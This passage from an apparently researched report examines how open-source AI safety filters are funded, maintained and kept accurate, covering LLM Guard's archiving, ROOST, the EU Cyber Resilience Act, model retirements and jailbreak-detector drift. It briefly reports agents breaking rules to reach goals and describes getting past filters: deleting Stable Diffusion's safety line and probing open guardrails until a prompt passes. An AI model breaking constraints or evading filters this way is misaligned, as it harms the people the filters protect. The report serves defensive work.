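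They also point to a difference in motive. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often takes away something the person could do before. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version. Such a user may not even need an old version, since anyone could switch off the safety filter that came with the open image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

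This difference in motive is convincing for models that people run for themselves, but it hardly applies to the bank. The bank installs a guardrail to protect itself from other people's messages, so it wants the better version and is more likely to miss the announcement than to ignore it. The attackers' advantage does apply, because anyone can download the same open-weights guardrail and privately try thousands of messages on it until one gets through. That message will probably also work on the bank's copy until the bank replaces it.

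Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative. They conceded that outside developers can patch simple bugs and pass the fixes back, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. They thought that releasing models in stages or giving vetted researchers special access could provide many of these benefits with less risk.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which describes the field in mid-2025, agrees that open weights have "no undo button". This mattered more by then because DeepSeek's open model had come close to the best closed ones. The report adds that well-meaning users who retrain a model for their own purposes can weaken its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often fail to show the damage. A company that retrains a model to keep it useful can therefore make it less safe.

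The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't take this as proof of safety. It proposes that developers release more capable models only as they produce evidence that they can control the risks, not that they keep all weights secret. Such a rule would apply before a release, but when a flaw turns up in a guardrail that people have already downloaded, its developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people running the old one hear about it.

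## The case that paid stewards make the difference

OpenSSL was open source both before and after Heartbleed, but it improved once companies and donors began paying people to work on it. That history supports a third view of safety code, that an open licence matters less than whether somebody has a job or a legal duty to maintain the code. On this view, someone choosing a guardrail would care more about who pays its maintainers, and what would happen if the payments stopped, than about its number of stars or contributors.

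### Who pays, and for how long

People often describe a project as "backed" by an organisation, but backing can mean quite different things.

| Who pays | What they usually promise | When it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company sponsor | Its own employees' time | Whenever the company's plans or owners change |
| A foundation | A neutral home for the project's name and code, with legal and administrative help | The home tends to last, but the engineers usually work for member companies, which can withdraw them |
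| A nonprofit with its own staff | Employees who build and maintain the software | When the grants run out |
| A government | Money for specified work | At the end of the programme |
| A paid maintenance service | Repairs on agreed terms for subscribers | At the end of the contract |

Only the last of these normally gives a user such as the bank a contract to enforce. In the other four, the payer's promise is to the project, to a funder or to the public. The arrangements also overlap. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), for example, has had a company sponsor, a foundation and public money.

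### A toolbox that IBM gave to a foundation

ART is a Python library for testing machine-learning models by attacking them. A developer can use it to alter a model's inputs, tamper with its training data, copy the model by querying it, or work out private facts about the people in the data. It also includes defences. IBM released it as open source in 2018 and developed it over several years in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*.

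In the summer of 2020, IBM gave ART to LF AI, a branch of the Linux Foundation now called LF AI & Data. The foundation dates the move to June, while the project's own site, Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, dates it to July. LF AI (2020) publicly announced ART on 22 September, together with two other IBM toolkits, one for fairness and one for explaining a model's decisions.

ART joined LF AI & Data as an "incubation" project and graduated in December 2021. The foundation promoted it because it was widely adopted, received steady contributions from several organisations and had documented open governance. ART had also earned a badge for good security practice. By then 343 people had contributed code on GitHub, and the project's contributors and adopters included people from Intel, Microsoft, General Motors and several universities. Graduation gave the project a vote on the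 foundation's technical council.

The foundation provided programme management, events, legal services and marketing, but not engineers. IBM had given up sole control of ART but continued to pay the people who did much of the work. After the donation, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* still described development as led by IBM's own team, and the project leader at graduation was an IBM researcher.

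This arrangement seems to have served ART well for some time. ART was at version 1.4 in the year of the donation, and IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* shows it at version 1.19 and still receiving changes in January 2025. But IBM has not left the project, and its departure would be the arrangement's hardest test. If IBM reassigned its researchers, contributors from other companies could become the lead maintainers and keep publishing under the same name, so users would get the next version from the usual place. The foundation could make that handover easy, but it has no staff engineers to assign if nobody volunteers.

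### A filter that was sold twice

LLM Guard also had paid developers. Laiyer AI, a small company, created the filter. Protect AI bought the company in January 2024, when users were downloading LLM Guard's detection models 2.5 million times a month (Protect AI, 2024). Protect AI kept the filter free and planned to sell a version with more features. Open-source work is often funded this way, with the free version attracting users and those who need more features paying for them.

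Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, agreed on 28 April 2025 to buy Protect AI, which maintained LLM Guard (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). LLM Guard's last release came three weeks later, on 19 May, and the sale closed on 22 July. The repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*. Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement, but Cankurt also reports a notice from Protect AI that it no longer maintains the code or the detection models.

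The releases therefore stopped after the two companies had agreed the sale but before Palo Alto Networks owned the project. Neither company seems to have explained why. Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) announced that Protect AI's technology and staff would become a cornerstone of Prisma AIRS, the company's commercial AI security platform, but it doesn't mention LLM Guard. A company that sells protection for running AI systems has little reason to pay for a free filter that does part of the same job, so the purchase probably contributed to the decision. Unlike Collin, the exhausted volunteer at xz, LLM Guard's developers had salaries, and their new employer had other work for them.

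Many people kept using LLM Guard. The download counter pepy.tech recorded 269,747 downloads in a 30-day period around June 2026, more than a year after the last release. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they test a program, but somebody had set up those systems and not changed them. Users had little warning, since the package's PyPI page still described its developers in May 2026 as "constantly improving and updating the repository".

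Other people tried to continue the work. LLM Guard has 468 forks on GitHub, though making one takes a single click and many are never changed. Akto, another security company, published its own version on 30 November 2025 and an update on 17 December, but PyPI (2025) listed nothing newer in May 2026.

The more ambitious fork, LLM Guard Rails, belongs to an individual developer and has reached version 0.3.18. Its PyPI page lists fixes for two vulnerabilities in LLM Guard's dependencies and for several bugs in the scanners, the separate checks that make up the filter. The fork runs on Python 3.13 and 3.14, while the original supports nothing newer than 3.12. It adds a scanner with more than ten built-in patterns for detecting threats to AI agents.

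The list does not include any retrained detection models. LLM Guard uses small models to recognise prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) and toxic language. Ben points out that nobody will retrain the archived models, and that the scanner for leaked passwords and access keys won't recognise key formats that providers introduce later. The fork has therefore kept up with changes in the underlying software much better than with changes in attacks. This is to be expected from a volunteer, because updating a dependency may take an evening, while retraining is the kind of work that occupied Sangfor's paid team. Anyone who switches to the fork also has to trust a developer they probably don't know, which the xz case showed can be risky.

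ART and LLM Guard both had paid developers, so pay doesn't explain why one outlasted the other. Ownership is a likelier explanation. If a foundation had owned LLM Guard, Palo Alto Networks could still have moved the staff to Prisma AIRS, but the developer of LLM Guard Rails could have applied to become a maintainer of the original. The fixes would then have gone out under the name that automated systems were already requesting. Two projects can't prove this, though, and their owners had different incentives. IBM had research reasons and a government programme for continuing with ART, while Protect AI's LLM Guard was free and competed with its new owner's product. IBM might have kept ART going for years without a foundation.

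### A nonprofit that does the maintenance itself

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) tries to supply the engineers that a foundation usually leaves to its members. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million, according to François's *Launching ROOST*. Its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropic foundations. McKay's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group* puts the sum at $27 million for the first four years. That is about $7 million a year until early 2029, enough for a permanent staff but small next to what a large platform spends on safety.

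François describes ROOST as an answer to a "market failure around safety technology", which is the free-rider problem from the previous section. The partners now in effect share the cost, and ROOST collects the money. Some likely beneficiaries haven't paid. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* noted at the launch that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the partners.

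In July 2025, the month Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, ROOST bought the technology of a startup called Cove in order to give it away. Cove sold a closed moderation service, which companies such as Notion used to review what people posted. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) calls buying the code "the easy part", because the software had run on Cove's own servers and customers could not have installed it themselves. Rebuilding it took several months. The rebuilt software, Coop, appeared in February 2026, and version 1.0 followed in June with tools to detect child abuse images and report them to the US clearing house.

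More than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop. ROOST also reports that one organisation with tens of millions of users cut its safety team's costs by about 95 per cent after switching to Coop, but it doesn't name the organisation or explain the calculation. Coop helps human moderators review posts, so it is not a chatbot guardrail. It connects to detection tools from Google and OpenAI, and a separate ROOST project distributes open safety models that anyone can run.

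Discord's reason for joining counts against the claim that openness hardly matters. François writes that losing access to Smyte, a moderation service, convinced Discord that a more open system was possible. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers almost immediately. LLM Guard's users also lost their supplier to a takeover. The open licence didn't provide them with a maintainer, but it let them keep their filters running and either install a fork or take months to choose a replacement.

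ROOST promises on its site to "release and maintain" its tools, and so far it has. But its first funding period has more than two years left, so nobody knows yet what will happen to the tools when the original grants end.

### Keeping retired projects alive

Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, maintains projects whose owners have left as part of its business. After Google archived Kaniko, a tool for packaging software, in 2025, Chainguard forked it and then set up a programme called EmeritOSS to do the same for other retired projects. Chainguard updates their dependencies and fixes known vulnerabilities but doesn't add features. The repaired source code is free, and customers pay for ready-built versions.

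This offer makes sense for a finished program like Kaniko, which only has to keep doing the same job safely. It would be less useful for a guardrail. Chainguard's maintenance would have left LLM Guard roughly where LLM Guard Rails leaves it now, as a secure copy of an ageing filter, unless somebody also paid to retrain the models. Chainguard can also drop a free fork when too few customers want the paid version, although somebody else could still take up the code.

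Groups of large companies have started to fund open-source security directly. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with technology and security companies including Palo Alto Networks. The project offered up to $100 million of free use of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

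For every dollar Glasswing gave to those organisations, Anthropic offered up to $25 of access to its own model, which is very good at finding flaws. Maintainers can also use the model to write fixes, but somebody still has to check them and publish a release. The coalitions have also, reasonably, focused mostly on widely used infrastructure, because a flaw in OpenSSL affects far more people than a flaw in one chatbot filter. A guardrail benefits when the libraries it depends on become safer, but this doesn't update its own rules or training data.

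### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, replaces some of this goodwill with legal duties. It applies to software and connected devices that companies supply on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on the "manufacturer", meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells a chatbot app is a manufacturer even if others wrote most of the code.

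The Act treats stewards separately. Article 3 defines an open-source software steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use, and which ensures those products remain viable. LF AI & Data would probably qualify for ART, and ROOST for Coop. An individual can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies, foundations and associations.

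Article 24 gives stewards three duties:

- They must write and document a security policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and the sharing of information about them.
- They must cooperate with the national authorities that supervise products, and show them the policy documents on request.
- They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as far as they are involved in developing the product, and severe security incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development.

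Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. More importantly for upkeep, Article 24 sets no minimum period of support, so a steward can meet every requirement for two years and then archive the project.

Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who contribute code to a project someone else is responsible for. Under the recitals, which guide interpretation, regular releases or financial support from companies do not by themselves make a project commercial. Charging for the software does, and charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can too. The developer of the imaginary bank filter would therefore be exempt. Protect AI's free version of LLM Guard might also have been exempt, depending on how closely it was tied to the paid product.

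Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the duties begin in stages. The rules for the bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, and manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. For a vulnerability, they have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report. Everything else, including Article 24, applies from 11 December 2027, so on a literal reading a steward's own duty to report also starts then.

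The Act may do more for open-source upkeep through the duties it places on manufacturers. They must check the components they build in, including free ones, and deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

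Once these rules apply, a company that sells a chatbot app with LLM Guard inside will have to deal with a vulnerability in the filter even though LLM Guard has been archived. The company will have to repair its own copy, pay somebody else to do it, or replace the filter. The threat of a large fine makes it more likely that one company using the filter has enough at stake to pay for a repair that others can share. The threat may also persuade several manufacturers to support a shared fork, since each would otherwise have to do the same work.

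The Act is less helpful for filters that are merely out of date. A filter that was never trained to recognise requests for gambling advice is working as its developer designed it, and a regulator would struggle to call that a security flaw. Some ways of getting past a guardrail may still count as vulnerabilities, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

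### Whether payment changes what maintainers do

Supporters of payment most often cite a figure from Tidelift's 2024 report on the state of the open-source maintainer, which was based on a survey of more than 400 maintainers. Paid maintainers were 55 per cent more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices, such as having a plan for handling vulnerability reports. About 60 per cent of the maintainers surveyed were unpaid.

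Tidelift sells subscriptions to companies and passes part of the money to maintainers who agree to follow specified practices. It therefore profits from the belief that payment works, and any of its own maintainers who answered the survey were following some of those practices because their contracts required it. The comparison also can't show whether the money or the good practices came first, since well-run projects may find it easier to attract money. The result still makes sense as evidence that maintainers do specific tasks, such as publishing a security policy, when a contract pays them to.

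General funding has a weaker record. In 2020, Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, academic researchers who don't sell maintenance services, studied donations to open-source projects. They found 25,885 projects on GitHub that asked for money, often to pay for engineering, but no clear evidence that donations affected how active a project was. Most donations are far too small to replace a salary. Before Heartbleed, a year of donations to OpenSSL would have paid for eight hours of work at its developers' consulting rate. The study is therefore little guide to what a full-time maintainer would achieve.

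Paying open-source contributors doesn't automatically lead them to work on security. In 2020, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed nearly 1,200 contributors. Employers paid almost half of them to contribute, yet on average the respondents spent only 2.3 per cent of their contribution time on security and showed little wish to spend more. Even if the paid half had done all the security work, it would have taken up less than 5 per cent of their time. One respondent called security a "soul-withering chore". The Linux Foundation depends on corporate members, who fund its security programmes, so it had some interest in finding a shortage of security work, but less in finding that paid contributors neglect it too.

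OpenSSL is still the best evidence that money can transform a project, because Walden could compare the same code base before and after the funding arrived. Heartbleed brought new volunteers and intense scrutiny at the same time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the money. Consulting clients had mostly bought features, while the later funders paid for work on the project itself. A company that wants its guardrail to keep up with new attacks would probably do best to pay for that kind of work and write retraining into the contract.

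## How quickly AI models are replaced and what each replacement breaks

The work of maintaining a guardrail depends partly on how often the models around it change. The bank's filter works with two models, the hosted one that judges each message and the chatbot's own. Suppose an engineer needs two weeks to adapt and retest the filter whenever either model changes. That averages one week of work a year if both models change every four years, and four weeks a year if both change every year.

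### The notice that providers give

Providers retire models mainly to save money and computing capacity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as its coding models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

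Google has used a looser system. *Gemini 弃用*, a Chinese version of its retirement schedule, listed "earliest" shutdown dates for models, about a year after their release. Developers knew from the start the minimum time a model would be available, but not when it would be shut down. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an earliest date of February 2026 and stayed available until June.

Published shutdown dates and notice periods are not fully reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. This gave users three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises six for generally available models, and its schedule lists no reason. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, users reported that the model had started returning errors before its listed shutdown date of 16 October 2026,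 and one wrote that their application was completely offline.

A model's retirement date can also depend on where a developer rents it. Anthropic's schedule doesn't cover Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user pointed out that one Google page gave a date while another listed none. If two banks run the same open-source filter but rent its model through different services, the filter could stop working at one bank months before the other.

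Anthropic's list of retirements gives a rough idea of how long models last. Going by the dates in their names, its 2024 models lasted between 12 and 25 months, and the 2025 models it has retired so far lasted between 12 and 14. The 2025 range is biased toward short lifetimes because it leaves out models that are still running, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, which could last two years. The two ranges therefore don't show that models are being replaced faster, and any measurement of recent models' lifetimes has to account for the same bias.

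### How long researchers keep using a model

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures how long scientists keep using a model, whether or not it has been retired. Trišović collected 108,514 papers that cite 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023. Most of these papers mention a model only as background, so she had another language model classify the citing sentences, which identified 22,504 papers that used a cited model in their research. The classifier missed about two in five of the sentences that described real use. This lowers the totals but has less effect on the timing of each model's rise and fall in use, because Trišović compared each model only with its own best year.

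She defines time to peak as a model's age when its use is highest. Lifespan is the unbroken period around the peak when use is at least half its peak level. If 400 papers used a model in its best year, its lifespan runs from when use reaches 200 papers a year to when it falls below 200. To smooth out noisy yearly counts, she fitted a parabola to each model's record and calculated both numbers from the curve.

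Models released in 2019 took an average of 4.0 years to reach their peak. That average fell to 3.4 years for 2020 models, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. Across individual models, each later year of release was associated with a 27 per cent shorter time to peak and a 23 per cent shorter lifespan. At that rate, if models released in one year have a lifespan of four years, those released three years later have a lifespan of about 1.8 years.

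Trišović could calculate these numbers only for models whose use had already peaked, which might make recent models look short-lived even if nothing had changed. Her data end in 2025, so a 2023 model that will peak in 2027 is left out, while one that peaked in 2024 is included. Few models were left out for this reason, because only three were still rising. But the 2023 models also have just three yearly counts each, and a parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so one weak year is enough to produce a "peak". Trišović advises caution about the 2023 models.

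To test for the bias, she repeated the calculation using only models with longer records. The yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27 per cent to 23.5 when she required at least three years of data, and to 18 when she required four. She argues that an artefact would have shrunk towards zero, which is a good reason to believe the trend is real. Its size is less certain, because excluding the newest models removed a third of the effect, and the test can't show whether those models really sped up the most or were just the hardest to measure. For time to peak, 18 per cent a year is probably the safer figure.

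A model's release year predicted its longevity much better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open. The evidence on openness is weak because 53 of the 55 models in the breakdown of time to peak had open weights, leaving only two for comparison. The predominance of open models also means that researchers mostly abandoned these models by choice, since nobody could have withdrawn copies that researchers had already downloaded.

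Closed models also become unavailable when their vendors retire them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examines the release and retirement dates of the 50 language models named most often in the abstracts of medical papers published from 2022 to March 2026. These models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, and almost 78 per cent of the mentions were of closed commercial models. Where a model had a retirement date, the median time from a paper's publication to that date was 538 days, or about 18 months. In 42 per cent of all mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

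The 42 per cent figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled retirement dates in July 2026, GPT-4o, the second most common model, had none announced, so they counted none of the roughly 1,300 GPT-4o papers as at risk. OpenAI has since scheduled its retirement for January 2027, which puts every GPT-4o paper published since January 2025 within the two-year window.

Guardrail research that relies on hosted models has the same weakness. If a team publishes a filter with its results on GPT-4o, a bank that reads the paper in February 2027 will be able to install the filter but not repeat the test.

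### What developers did when a model shut down

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) looked at how the developers of open-source applications responded when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) whose messages named a retired model alongside a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 from 2024 to September 2026. Kim could match 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

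A keyword search also picks up commits that merely tidy a list of models or update documentation. Two researchers therefore independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that 62 per cent were genuine migrations. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, which made developers look more punctual than they were. In the raw data, 72 per cent of matched commits came after the shutdown date. After Kim adjusted for the false matches, the estimate rose to 82 per cent, plus or minus two or three points.

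The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown, and only 55 per cent of late commits arrived within three months. Projects with more than 100 stars did no better than projects with none. Experience didn't seem to help much either. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73 per cent of the time, both for the first retirement and for later ones, although in later retirements they reacted faster once the model had gone.

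Only some late migrations fixed something that had broken. Of the genuine migrations made after a shutdown, 40 per cent repaired a live application, 45 per cent were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14 per cent tidied up lists of models. Some developers had presumably stopped using the model in time and cleaned up the code later. Since 82 per cent of migrations came after a shutdown, these figures suggest that about a third of all migrations were late repairs to something people were using.

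Kim's method understates the damage because it misses applications that nobody ever migrated, some of which have probably been failing ever since. It also makes developers look less prepared than they are, because it misses some of the best-run projects. A team that keeps the model's name in a server setting can switch in time without changing any code, leaving no commit to find.

Longer notice seems to help, though the evidence is weaker than Kim's main comparison suggests. Migrations were late in 89 per cent of cases after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with 13 per cent after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots. Kim estimates that making a notice period about 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. At that rate, tripling a 60-day notice would reduce the late share from 89 per cent to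 about 65 per cent.

But this comparison covers only 13 retirements, and the correlation across them is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. OpenAI announced four of them about six months ahead, and the late share among those four ranged from 59 to 97 per cent. The Assistants API was also unusual because developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan early. A year's notice looks useful, but the benefit of giving six months' notice instead of two is much less clear.

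Developers seem not to treat a vague shutdown date as a deadline. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers kept moving off the model at a steady rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July. By contrast, in the week after some of Anthropic's model shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week.

### Small edits and missing tests

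Most of the migrations were small. In 94 per cent of them, developers had to edit the program's code because they had written the model's name into it, usually in one file. Kim's median figures show that the amount of work depended heavily on how the application used the model.

| How the application uses the model | Files changed | Lines added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends it prompts | 2 | 6 |
| Lets it act as an agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
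| Has it answer from retrieved documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned version of it | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 commits. In the hand-checked sample, the three heavier types needed between 224 and 411 lines, so the gap between prompting and the other types is more certain than the exact figure for fine-tuning.

The bank's filter only sends prompts, so its developer could probably replace the model's name in a few minutes. Counting lines of code understates the work because it leaves out the time needed to check whether the filter still catches what it used to. Many developers may skip that check. Only 4.5 per cent of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite (a set of tests that compares new behaviour with old). Some teams will have tested without saying so, but only 11 per cent of the commits added any testing code.

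In about 8 per cent of the genuine migrations, the application had failed silently. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything, because its error handling returned that answer whenever a request failed. The bank's filter would also fail silently, because it lets messages through when a request fails. If its developer were as late as the median in Kim's data, the chatbot would run unfiltered for more than five weeks.

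A common interface such as Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail makes swapping models easier but doesn't ensure that it happens on time. Kim found that 3 per cent of migrations were in projects that already routed their requests through such an interface, and 70 per cent of those migrations were late. The median fix added 20 lines in projects with an interface and 8 in projects without one, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one. Kim nevertheless concludes that the interface reduces the size of the fix.

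### Why a filter needs retesting on the new model

Some filters can't be moved to the successor model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to train new versions. For example, a bank that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to recognise requests for help with gambling would lose that filter on 14 January and could no longer use the service to rebuild it on a newer OpenAI model. It would have to write the policy into a prompt or retrain an open-weights model, as Sangfor does.

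Replacing the chatbot's model can weaken an unchanged filter too, because the new model may be far more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Using mainly software tasks, METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The time horizon reflects skill at well-defined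 technical work, so it doesn't measure how much harder the newer models are to filter. It does suggest that a company upgrading its chatbot after a year gives an output filter quite different material to check.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers assess those of newer models. A judge is a model that picks the better of two answers to a question. They collected answers to difficult maths problems from nine models, which fell into two clear groups. The weaker, generally older models got 17 to 26 per cent right, and the stronger, generally newer ones got 42 to 50 per cent. They then trained judges on the weaker group's answers and tested them on answers from both groups.

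On the maths problems, every judge was less accurate with the stronger models' answers. Part of the drop may be because a good model's mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining on those answers consistently improved the judges, so some of the loss came from outdated training. Judges trained on the newer models' answers also did fairly well on the older ones. If the same holds for guardrails, a maintainer could retrain them on the latest models with little loss of accuracy for users who haven't upgraded. Choosing between maths answers is a different task from spotting harmful ones, though, so how quickly guardrails lose accuracy needs to be measured separately.

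The new model may also behave worse than the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on scenarios in which an agent might break a rule to reach its goal. The violation rate fell in five of the nine pairs and rose in four. The largest increases were 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT.

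Refusal rates also change between models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which followed eight model releases, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. A chatbot's refusals can hide gaps in its filter. If the old model refused to help with gambling, the bank might never have noticed that its filter let those requests through. A new model that answers them would expose the gap, and the filter would seem to have suddenly got worse.

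Some evidence suggests that upgrades are less disruptive than this. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varies less between generations of one model family than between families. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models of about the same size, excessive refusals on a toxic-language test rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 per cent. Most developers do stay within a family. Kim found that only about 8 per cent of the commits that named a new model moved to a different provider.

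Both kinds of result can be right, because a model may respond to a single toxic prompt much as its predecessor did and still behave differently as an agent pursuing a goal over many steps. The bank can reasonably expect a new version of the same model to behave similarly in simple conversations. But if its chatbot can also move money, the bank has much less reason to rely on tests of the old version.

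### What open weights change

A bank that runs its filter on downloaded weights doesn't face a shutdown date. Trišović notes that researchers can run archived weights indefinitely with free tools, and Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights alongside any paper whose results need to stay reproducible long term. Similarly, if a guardrail's developers archived the exact model they tested, anyone could repeat the test years later. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models available again some day, but for now developers can't run their filters on them.

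Even if a filter's model stays the same, the rest of the system can change. If the bank upgrades its chatbot, the old filter has to check the new model's answers, a situation that Singh and colleagues found difficult for their judges. The bank could freeze the chatbot too, but it would then miss a year or more of improvements while its competitors upgraded. Either way, it would still have to deal with new attacks and security fixes.

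People who know an old open model also gradually stop working with it. In Trišović's data, use of the typical 2023 model peaked after a year and a half, and nearly all the models she studied were free to download. As researchers move on, fewer are likely to look for faults in a guardrail built on such a model or publish new training data for it. The bank may not notice, because users of a downloaded filter never get the error that users of a hosted filter see when its model is withdrawn.

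## How quickly a safety filter loses accuracy and what retraining restores

Users of a downloaded filter have to measure its mistakes to tell whether it has fallen behind. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful message that the filter lets through, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless message that it blocks. Most filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

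Suppose customers send the bank's chatbot 100,000 harmless messages a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the filter would block 1,000 of them, and at 0.1 per cent it would block 100. Attacks are much rarer than harmless messages, so a company will usually accept more missed attacks to keep false alarms low. Distribution shift can increase either kind of mistake as people's messages become less like those in the filter's training data.

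### Nine months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were "universal", meaning templates that work with almost any harmful request pasted into them. About 900 came from Discord, Reddit and two prompt-sharing sites. The researchers built the other 3,000 from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on templates. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a harmful request to each. Most of the attacks are therefore a reconstruction of what people probably used, but the benign prompts are real messages from a public chatbot service.

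The researchers trained a detector, a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent in nine months.

The direction of this change is more certain than its size. An average month in the dataset has about 390 attacks, so 5.5 per cent is only about 21 prompts. The researchers ran the last-month comparison once, and many of the misses could come from one or two hard-to-detect templates that became popular late in the year.

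A filter's age also mattered less than the choice of filter. At a looser false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the unchanged detector missed 2.0 per cent of attacks over the whole period, while Meta's ready-made Prompt Guard missed 13.1 per cent. However, the detector had an advantage because it was trained on attacks from the same sources as the test.

### Retraining a filter on its own verdicts

The obvious remedy is to have people label new messages and retrain the filter on them, but labelling everything costs too much. Piet and colleagues tested a cheaper method called self-training:

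1. People label the first month of messages, and the developers train the detector on them.
2. The detector classifies every message that arrives in the following week.
3. The developers add those messages to the training data, treating the detector's verdicts as correct labels.
4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far, put the new version into service and return to step 2.

Retraining a detector on attacks it has already caught can work if attacks change slowly, even though it looks circular. A new variant of a familiar template is then similar enough to the old one for the detector to catch it. Once that variant is in the training data, the detector has a better chance of catching the next one, which might otherwise have been too different.

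| False-alarm rate | Period | Misses without retraining | Misses with weekly self-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Whole period | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Last month | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | Whole period | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Last month | 2.5% | 0.3% |

At the stricter false-alarm rate, self-training cut the average miss rate from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Retraining every week on human labels for every message did no better. In the final month, detectors retrained monthly did as well as those retrained weekly.

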